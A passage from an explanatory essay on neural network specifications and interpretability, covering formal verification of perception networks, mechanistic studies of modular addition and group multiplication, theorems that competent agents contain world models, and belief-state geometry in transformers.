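If the verifier shows that neither case is possible, the network has the property and the car in the model stays on the road. The numbers 2.75 and 5.25 are meaningless to someone thinking about roads, so Daggitt and colleagues built a tool that produces them automatically from a specification in metres. They use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical method for linking proofs about the network to proofs about the rest of the system.

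The tool can close the gap here because a simple formula converts positions to network inputs, and that formula can be inverted algebraically. The pedestrian detector's input is millions of pixel values that depend on the street, the light, the weather and the lens, and nobody has a formula for that dependence.

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, try to overcome this by using other networks as translators. Given the requirement "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", a language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude"). A second model, which finds objects from a description, marks the beak in a particular picture, and the user can reject the marking. A program then writes the formal property that no way of masking the marked pixels changes the network's classification, and passes it to an unmodified verifier.

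In the first step, the language models identified the object in 85% to 98% of cases and the operation in 95% to 100%, on a dataset of bird pictures and a table of credit applicants. The rest is easy for the credit data, because "age" is one of the columns. Finding the right part of a bird was much harder. The best single setting succeeded in 55% of cases, and at least one setting succeeded in 83%. Reaching 83% in practice would require a way to tell which setting was right in each case.

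The formal property also loses some of the original meaning. It requires the network to classify the bird the same way as before, rather than correctly, so a network that misidentifies the bird with its beak showing can pass by misidentifying it the same way again. The property covers only one picture, so a user who wants it to hold for birds in general has to repeat the process for each picture, and still can't cover pictures not yet taken. The approach lets people state requirements about beaks without choosing pixels by hand, but it does not define a beak.

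### Specifications in the network's own terms

If people can't define "the road bends to the right" in pixels, perhaps they can define it in terms of the network's internal activity. The specification then depends on the explanation instead of the other way around, because researchers have to find out what the activations represent before they can write the requirement.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network from the car maker Audi that takes camera images and computes the next point the car should steer towards. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far left when the road bends right. People labelled images as showing a right-hand bend or not, and the researchers trained a small additional network, the detector, to predict the label from the activations in a layer near the output.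 They then asked a verifier whether any combination of activations in that layer could make the detector report a right-hand bend while the main network steered far left. If no combination can, then no image can either, because every image produces some combination of activations in that layer.

Allowing every combination of activations would make the proof too hard, so the researchers allowed only activations within the limits observed on the training data, which came from a stretch of German motorway. The proof holds only within those limits, so a monitor in the car has to warn when activations leave them.

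Under these conditions they proved the requirement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and suspected that the network was the reason. For some other properties, such as whether the adjacent lanes had traffic, the detector did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the layers near the output discard information that the steering task doesn't need. If so, a requirement about adjacent traffic can't be written in terms of that layer.

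In 2023, Geng and others proposed using *neural activation patterns* as specifications, which need no additional network. A pattern gives each hidden unit one of three states: 0 if its activation must be zero, 1 if it must be positive, and \* if either is allowed. To find the pattern for handwritten 1s, researchers run many pictures of 1s through the network. With a threshold of 99%, a unit gets state 1 if at least 99% of the pictures activate it, state 0 if at least 99% leave it at zero, and \* otherwise. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every input that fits the pattern as a 1, however far the input is from any known picture.

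For example, Network C returns the larger of x and y. Its units compute ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x − y), ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). Suppose the researchers want a pattern for the cases in which the output is x, and collect examples in which both numbers are positive and x is larger. All the examples produce the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), and every input that fits it gives the output x. But the output is also x when x = −3 and y = −5, which produce (0, 1, 1, 0). The pattern is stricter than it needs to be because its first two entries depend only on the sign of x + y, which doesn't determine which number is larger.

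Geng and colleagues look for minimal patterns to address this problem. One of their methods starts from the strict pattern, changes one unit at a time to \*, and keeps the change if the verifier can still prove the property. In network C this can end with (\*, \*, 1, \*), which also covers negative numbers. On their networks, minimal patterns involved far fewer units than the strict ones and enlarged the verifiable region by several orders of magnitude. Verification was too slow for VGG-19, a large image network, so they estimated which units mattered from gradients and from altered pictures that fool the network. The units they found seem to respond to meaningful visual features, but they did not prove the property for this network.

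They also hope that minimal patterns will show which units are responsible for a robust classification. Network C is a reason for some caution, because it has two minimal patterns that name different units. If the method relaxes the units in order, it ends with (\*, \*, \*, 0) instead, because y − x not being positive is also enough to make the output x. Neither pattern is the only correct explanation of that output.

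One objection is that a standard written in the network's own concepts will share the network's errors. This is largely true of activation patterns, because both the pattern and the output are facts about the network. Suppose a badly written 7 produces the pattern for 1. The network classifies it as a 1, and the theorem that every input with this pattern is classified as a 1 remains true. Geng and colleagues say that an input which fits a verified pattern provably belongs to the class, but that class is defined by the network's own classifications.

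The Audi property is less exposed, because engineers can define "far left" as a steering direction without looking inside the network. Only the condition, "the road bends to the right", relies on activations. The detector's false alarms are harmless because they only add cases that the proof has to cover, but its misses can hide violations. If glare makes a right-hand bend produce the activations typical of a left-hand one, the detector misses the bend and the network may steer far left, which the requirement forbids. The proof remains valid because it covers only images in which the detector finds a right-hand bend.

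People label the images, so the detector's misses can be counted. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image has the property and the detector misses it. They conclude that the proof gives a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the training images the detector misses are safe. This figure can mislead when the property is rare. If one image in a hundred shows a sharp right-hand bend and the detector misses half of those, γ is 0.005 and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof covers only half of the bends. The detector's miss rate among images with the property would be more informative. Both figures are estimated from a sample of images labelled by people, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that test of the detector.

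A detector trained separately on pixels, like the one Elboher and colleagues use, makes its own mistakes but is less likely to fail on the same pictures as the network under test. De Millo and colleagues objected that checking a program against its specification has value only if people wrote the two independently. An activation pattern fails this condition almost completely, because researchers read it off the network itself. The definition of factorial stays the same when a programmer rewrites the program, but when developers retrain a network, the old pattern may no longer fit anything, and researchers have to read off a new one. In that respect the pattern is an explanatory model, which people correct to match the network. An explanation derived from it would only repeat what researchers had already found by looking inside the network.

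## Does the specified behaviour determine the mechanism a network learns?

The three networks that return the larger of two numbers show that different mechanisms can satisfy the same specification. But people chose those weights by hand, and training might always produce the same mechanism for a given task. If it did, researchers could explain every network trained on that task by studying one of them. They have tested this most thoroughly on small mathematical tasks, where the specification is short, exact and complete.

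### Addition on a circle

The best-studied task is addition modulo a prime number p, in which the network is given whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by p. For example, if p = 5, the correct output for 3 and 4 is 2.

To add two numbers modulo p, a programmer would probably add them and subtract p if the total reached p. A table of all the answers would also work. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113 and found that it ended up using neither method. A transformer is the type of network behind language models, in which a step called attention mixes information from different parts of the input. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong. It got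 the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement called *grokking*.

The trained network places the numbers around a circle. The number n gets the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's *frequency*, and the network represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and a total that goes past a full turn comes back round to the right remainder. The network combines the two inputs using the identities

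cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

With p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which belong to the angle 144°, the position of 2. The scores are:

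| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With p = 113, the answers on a single circle are so close together that the best wrong ones score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

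Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

The specification contains nothing about circles or cosines. A mathematician might have guessed that the network would use them, since angles are a natural way to represent remainders, but the guess would still have needed testing.

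### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and asked whether similar networks always learn it. For p = 59, they compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed, so that it could only add the two inputs in constant proportions. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one with fixed attention used a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

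The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and doubling its angle gives the angle for a + b. The doubling needs only absolute values, which pairs of ReLU units can compute, as in network C. The Clock algorithm has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, which adjustable attention makes possible. The Pizza score for an answer c is

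|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It makes the network less confident about numbers that are far apart on the circle, even when their sum is the same:

| Inputs (p = 5, k = 1) | Right answer | Its Clock score | Its Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

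Both algorithms choose 2 every time. The Pizza algorithm fails completely only when the two points are exactly opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, and a network can use several circles to compensate for pairs that are nearly opposite.

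To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The researchers also trained networks to the same specification with attention at many settings between fixed and fully adjustable. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock as attention became more adjustable, and wider networks switched at more adjustable settings.

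Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that got every validation example right, only 34% passed the test for circular arrangements, and with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have been nearly circular, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including theirs, but these pass rates suggest that the regularity partly reflects which networks researchers chose to analyse.

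Even the Pizza algorithm left part of the mechanism unexplained, because its "double the angle" step was in effect only a specification for one layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this step by listing its outputs for all inputs, without finding out how the units carried it out.

### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the learned mechanisms vary less than they seem to. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and plotted each group's inputs for every pair of numbers. Both networks produced the same filled disc, the shape expected from the Pizza algorithm. The same pattern appeared across hundreds of newly trained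 networks. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

They back this up with a theorem, which assumes that each unit in the first hidden layer receives one wave that depends on a and another of the same frequency that depends on b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If the angles φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the group of units forms a disc. If they are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Trained transformers formed discs, as did plain networks that add the two inputs before the first hidden layer. Plain networks that receive the inputs side by side formed tori. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus, so they count all these networks as using one family of shapes. But whether a network flattens the torus depends on its architecture, which the specification doesn't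 cover.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, find agreement at a more abstract level among plain networks and transformers of various depths. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that circle, and a few circles combined leave only one number.

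They compare the pattern to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could implement the pattern in very different ways. Whether trained networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the explanation needs. The description "use several circles to narrow down the answer" fits far more networks than any account of how the units combine a and b.

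The abstract account didn't come straight from the specification either. McCracken and colleagues first guessed that networks would use the exact theorem when the modulus had factors. They changed the guess after finding that networks often used just one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that didn't. They also can't explain why networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input table use every available frequency, while adding such a table or more layers cuts the number to a handful.

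### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 input pairs, so testing them all can show that a network's answers are right, whichever algorithm it uses. Most applications have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a test can miss differences like the one that appeared only when x exceeded y by more than 100.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) showed how common this is by repeatedly training models with the same procedure and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on *stress tests*, which probe particular kinds of unusual input. For example, image classifiers that performed similarly on normal pictures performed differently when the pictures were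 pixelated or had altered contrast. The training procedure and test score together did not determine the models' behaviour, so they could not have determined the mechanism either.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Addition modulo p is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. It receives only a label for each rearrangement, with no information about where the objects go.

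Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this by multiplying matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers that can stand for a rotation or reflection, and multiplying two matrices gives the effect of doing one after the other. On this account, the network looks up matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its inputs, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

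tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because c⁻¹ then undoes a and b exactly. For addition modulo p the matrices are rotations of a circle, so the account includes Nanda and colleagues' algorithm as a special case. In the main S₅ network, two families of matrices accounted for about 85% of the variation in the scores.

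Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this setup and reached a different conclusion. They said the network's units sort rearrangements into *cosets*, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5. They found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1.

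A unit can test whether the combined rearrangement is in that coset, meaning that it moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to some middle place, and the second moves an object from some middle place to place 5. The combined rearrangement is in the coset exactly when these two middle places are the same. Suppose the unit assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, then subtracts the value of the first rearrangement's middle place from the value of the second's. If both middle places are place 3, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. If the second rearrangement takes its object from place 2 instead, the result is 2 − 0 = 2. The result is zero only when the middle places match, and 25 such tests are enough to identify any rearrangement.

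Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution stopped the two contributions from cancelling, and accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0%. Reversing both signs made no difference. They also replaced the ReLU, which discards the size of a negative total, with the absolute value, which keeps it. The loss fell further, as one would expect if all that matters is whether the total is zero.

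Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both research teams had described individual units correctly but had missed how the units work together. The smaller group S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, is easier to picture. If each corner of a tetrahedron stands for one of the objects, every rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. A matrix can describe this transformation, and where it sends each corner gives information about cosets. Wu and colleagues found sets of points like these corners in the weights of trained networks. For S₅, the simplest set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

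Researchers trained 100 networks on the symmetric group S₅, using the same specification and architecture and varying only the random starting weights. They claimed to understand only about half of the networks, those for which their explanation led to a proof of the network's accuracy. In many of the others, they found specific departures from the explanation, such as missing pairs of points.

Everyone in this dispute accepted the same specification, which fixes the right answer for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, but both methods meet it.

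### When evidence from inside does not settle the explanation

When a network's behaviour doesn't determine its mechanism, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms, looking inside the network may show which one it learned. But internal evidence can also fit more than one explanation. In the dispute over S₅, both groups could see every weight and activation and still disagreed.

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. They concluded that an intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

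Researchers commonly either start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or start with a circuit and try to interpret it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests both strategies on small trained networks and finds that neither gives a unique explanation. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each had several valid interpretations, and a single algorithm could match several places in the network. Many incompatible explanations passed even strict causal tests.

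Addition modulo 2 is small enough to show how this can happen. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. In an arithmetical explanation, h₁ counts the ones, and the network subtracts 2 if the count reaches 2. In a logical explanation, h₁ detects whether at least one input is 1, h₂ detects whether two are, and the output is 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

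To decide between them, a researcher could run the network on x = 1 and y = 0 but replace h₁ with its value from x = y = 1. This changes h₁ from 1 to 2 and the output from 1 to 2. According to the logical explanation, h₁ was already on, so the output should have stayed the same. The logical explanation therefore fails if the researcher compares exact outputs, but it passes this and every other swap of this kind if they count any output above ½ as "on". The arithmetical explanation passes by either standard.

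A stricter standard can therefore rule out some explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a faithful explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This favours the arithmetical explanation here, because the logical one does not explain why h₁ is 2 rather than 1. The requirement is harder to apply to a large network, because a useful explanation has to leave out most of the detail and researchers can disagree about which detail matters.

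### Training does not choose at random

A specification may allow countless mechanisms, but training doesn't choose among them at random. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers know the architecture, data, loss and weight-update rule exactly, and can measure everything that happens during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a theory that uses these facts to predict what networks learn. Its predictions would be derived from these facts as well as the specification. However, they expect the theory to deal mainly in broad statistics, so it might predict how many circles a network uses but not how its units combine them.

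Training is already known to favour some mechanisms over others. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks the weights. The network first memorised its training examples, then built the circular mechanism, and then lost the memorised answers as the weights shrank. Without weight decay or similar pressure, grokking did not occur. Weight decay is therefore a reason to expect a general method rather than a table of answers, even though both fit the training data.

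Networks also seem more likely to learn mechanisms that need fewer units. Two of the matrix families for S₅ have the same size, yet Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of points each family needs. The family learned more often can work with 5 points and therefore 25 units, one for each ordered pair, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 units.

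These preferences narrow the choice of mechanism but don't always determine it. Chughtai and colleagues could describe the whole family of circuits that their account allows, but which of these a network learned, and in what order, varied with the random seed. They took this as evidence that networks share general principles but don't all learn the same circuits.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, narrow the choice further for group tasks. They computed before training where a network's internal representation of the inputs would end up, which left two equally small candidates for S₅. All twenty of their ordinary training runs settled on the same candidate, and they do not know why. When they shifted the starting weights slightly towards the other candidate, all ten runs settled on that one, which shows that it was still possible.

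## When can internal structure be predicted from the task before looking inside?

Jeong, Kim and Hwang narrowed the representations that a network could learn for S₅ to two candidates before training it. Other researchers have also predicted a network's internal structure before looking inside, and several of their predictions have held up well. All of these predictions are derived using premises beyond the task itself. Adding premises usually determines more of the mechanism, but the derivation then applies to fewer networks.

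### Does competence require a model of the world?

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that reaches a wide range of goals almost as reliably as possible must encode a model of its environment, so a large collection of habits is not enough. The good regulator theorem of 1970, which had seemed to establish much the same, is weaker because it counts any fixed rule for choosing actions as a model, even one that picks the same action every time.

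In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities, one for each combination of s, a and s′. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The theorem covers any agent that meets the following condition for every goal with up to n sub-goals:

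agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

This is a *regret* condition, because it limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best agent reaches 80% of the time. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate each P with an error of at most

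√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, that is about 0.07.

The calculation uses the agent's choices between bets to estimate a probability. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the agent must press it ten times. The agent's first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times, and the agent succeeds if its bet is correct. When r = 6, the best agent bets on "more than 6", which wins 65% of the time. When r = 7, it switches to "at most 7", which wins 62% of the time. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can conclude that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, a switch at 70 narrows this to between 0.694 and 0.704.

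An imperfect agent can switch slightly in the wrong place, which makes the estimate less precise but still useful. If δ = 0.4, for example, the agent may still bet on "more than 7" when r = 7, but it can't bet on "more than 8" when r = 8, because that bet wins only 15% of the time.

Apart from competence, the theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents violated the regret condition because they failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

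This is the closest any result comes to deriving something internal from required behaviour alone, but its conclusion is limited to showing that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. It doesn't establish where the network stores that information or in what form. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and one could still use the bets to recover 0.7 from it, even though 0.7 appeared nowhere in the table. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

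The theorem also does not cover agents whose goals all concern only the next state, because they can behave perfectly without a world model. Richens and colleagues constructed a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that is optimal for such goals whatever the value of P, so nobody can work out P from it.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a related theorem about agents that cope with changes in their environment. In their setup, an experimenter intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what the intervention was. If the agent's expected score stays within δ of the best possible after every intervention in a large set, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment, including which variables influence which others. The model covers every variable that affects the score and is exact when δ is zero.

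The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its guess. Suppose an agent scores a point for guessing whether Y is 0 or 1, and Y is normally 1 with an unknown probability p. An experimenter announces that she will force Y to be 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance that Y is 1 is then (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from 1 to 0 when this falls below ½. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.8. The experimenter can repeat the test with another variable, X, held at different values. If the switching point moves, X influences Y.

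This theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program classifies pictures. It also excludes a few finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on simulated decisions in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, rather than on large trained networks.

The two theorems show that different kinds of competence require different knowledge. To cope with interventions on X and Y, an agent must encode whether X influences Y or Y influences X at a given moment, but it doesn't need to encode this to pursue new goals in an unchanging environment.

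Later work removed some of the premises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state, and needed far fewer goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required only that regret be low on average, and showed that if two histories call for clearly different bets, an agent with low regret can't usually have the same memory contents after both. This is a claim about internal states, but as Nayebi notes, no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states when none of its goals depend on the difference.

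### The geometry of an ideal predictor's beliefs

Predicting the form of a representation requires knowing more about the task. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, had that knowledge because they generated all the training data themselves, using *hidden Markov models*. These models move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The network receives only the symbols.

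One of their examples emits sequences of the form 0, 1, random, 0, 1, random, and so on, where "random" is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It has three hidden states: S₀ is about to emit 0, S₁ is about to emit 1, and Sᵣ is about to emit the random symbol. A predictor that knows these rules but joins the sequence at an unknown point can still work out how likely each state is. This list of probabilities is its *belief state*. To update it, one multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state would emit the observed symbol, moves the result to the state that follows, and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. In symbols, the belief state η becomes

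η′ = ηT / (ηT**1**),

where T is the table of probabilities for the observed symbol and **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the entries.

| Symbols seen | Chance of S₀ | Chance of S₁ | Chance of Sᵣ | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

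Both "1, 0" and "0, 1" leave the next symbol completely uncertain, but after "0, 1" the symbol after next must be 0. A predictor that remembered only its forecast for the next symbol would lose this information and make worse forecasts later. This is the reason to expect a network trained only to predict the next symbol to keep track of the whole belief state.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief state for every possible sequence produces a figure that can be computed before any training. For another process with three hidden states, called Mess3, this figure is a fractal, with smaller copies of a pattern nested inside larger ones, so it would be hard to arrive at by accident.

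Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded 64 activations at its last layer. They then used linear regression, which finds the best-fitting weighted sums, to estimate the three belief probabilities from the activations. The estimates reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the activations, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. These controls make it unlikely that the regression produced the fractal from activations that don't represent it, which can sometimes happen when there are enough activations.

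In a process with 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol, the predicted figure appeared in all the layers taken together but not in any single layer. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

The network here is required to predict almost perfectly. The most important added premise is an exact description of the process that produced the data. Even these premises don't imply that a weighted sum is enough to read off the beliefs. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solves the 36-state task perfectly without such a linear representation, so the finding that training leads to the linear form came from experiment. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer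 representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, contain the same geometry.

Sometimes the theory allows more than one number of dimensions, and an experiment is needed to show which one training favours. In Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), *Transformers learn factored representations*, the data came from five independent processes whose outputs were combined into a single symbol. With three dimensions per process, a joint representation of all the possibilities needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10. Both allow optimal prediction. The trained transformers used about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, so that separate tracking lost information, the networks still began with the compact form and added dimensions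 later.

### From toy data to language models

Nobody can write down the process that generates ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect that its belief states would need more dimensions than a transformer has, so the network would have to compress them in a way their theory doesn't predict.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave existing language models sequences generated by 40 known processes. Each sequence had 20,000 symbols, written as the letters F, Q and V. Most of the processes were newly designed, so they were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. In all six models, linear regression recovered the predicted belief states from activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. Changing the part of the activations that represented the belief also shifted the models'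 predictions in the expected direction.

These figures probably overstate the match. The regression could also recover much of the belief state from activations produced by sequences with only short-range patterns. The model studied most closely typically predicted about as well as a method that looks at only the last three to five symbols, although the model's activations held enough information to do better. The processes were also chosen for their distinctive geometry.

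Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each new word fragment there was a 5% chance that the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text partly tracked which direction was active (R² = 0.49). However, a comparison network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the eight directions, not from learning how they follow one another.

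The better evidence was the network's arrangement of the eight directions. Their average activations lay partly on a ring, and of all 2,520 possible orders around it, the true order fitted best. The true order did not stand out in the comparison networks. It is still unclear whether belief geometry exists for the hidden variables of natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for candidates and found only one that both prediction and intervention supported.

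### Deriving structure from symmetry

Some tasks have a symmetry, which is a change to the input that should not change the output. For example, an object detector might have to give the same answer for every rotation of a picture. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Harmonics of Learning* that under certain conditions this requirement forces a network's weights to take the form of waves.

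The simplest case needs only one unit. Suppose it reads four numbers arranged in a circle, x₀ to x₃, and outputs the size of

w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

The weights are complex numbers, which can be drawn as points in a plane. Multiplying a weight by a complex number of size 1 rotates it about the origin. The unit must give the same output when every input moves one place round the circle. Moving the inputs has the same effect as moving the weights the other way, so the lists (w₀, w₁, w₂, w₃) and (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₀) must always give results of equal size. This is possible only if one list is the other multiplied by some c of size 1. Each weight is then c times the one before, and four steps lead back to the first weight, so c⁴ = 1 and c must be a rotation by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Starting from a weight of 1, a rotation of 90° gives horizontal positions 1, 0, −1, 0 and vertical positions 0,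 1, 0, −1, which are the values of a cosine and a sine. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of waves in networks trained on modular addition.

The full theorem covers any finite group of symmetries, including groups such as S₅, where the order of operations matters. Marchetti and colleagues trained a network of the kind the theorem requires to ignore a group of symmetries, and recovered the group's whole multiplication table from the network's weights.

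But "of the required kind" is a substantial premise about the architecture, and without it the behaviour does not imply waves. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₃). Moving the inputs round the circle only makes the units swap roles, so the output doesn't change, yet each unit reads one input and there are no waves. The theorem doesn't cover this network because it requires that two sets of weights of the same size that compute the same function differ only by a turn within each unit, and here they can differ by a swap between units.

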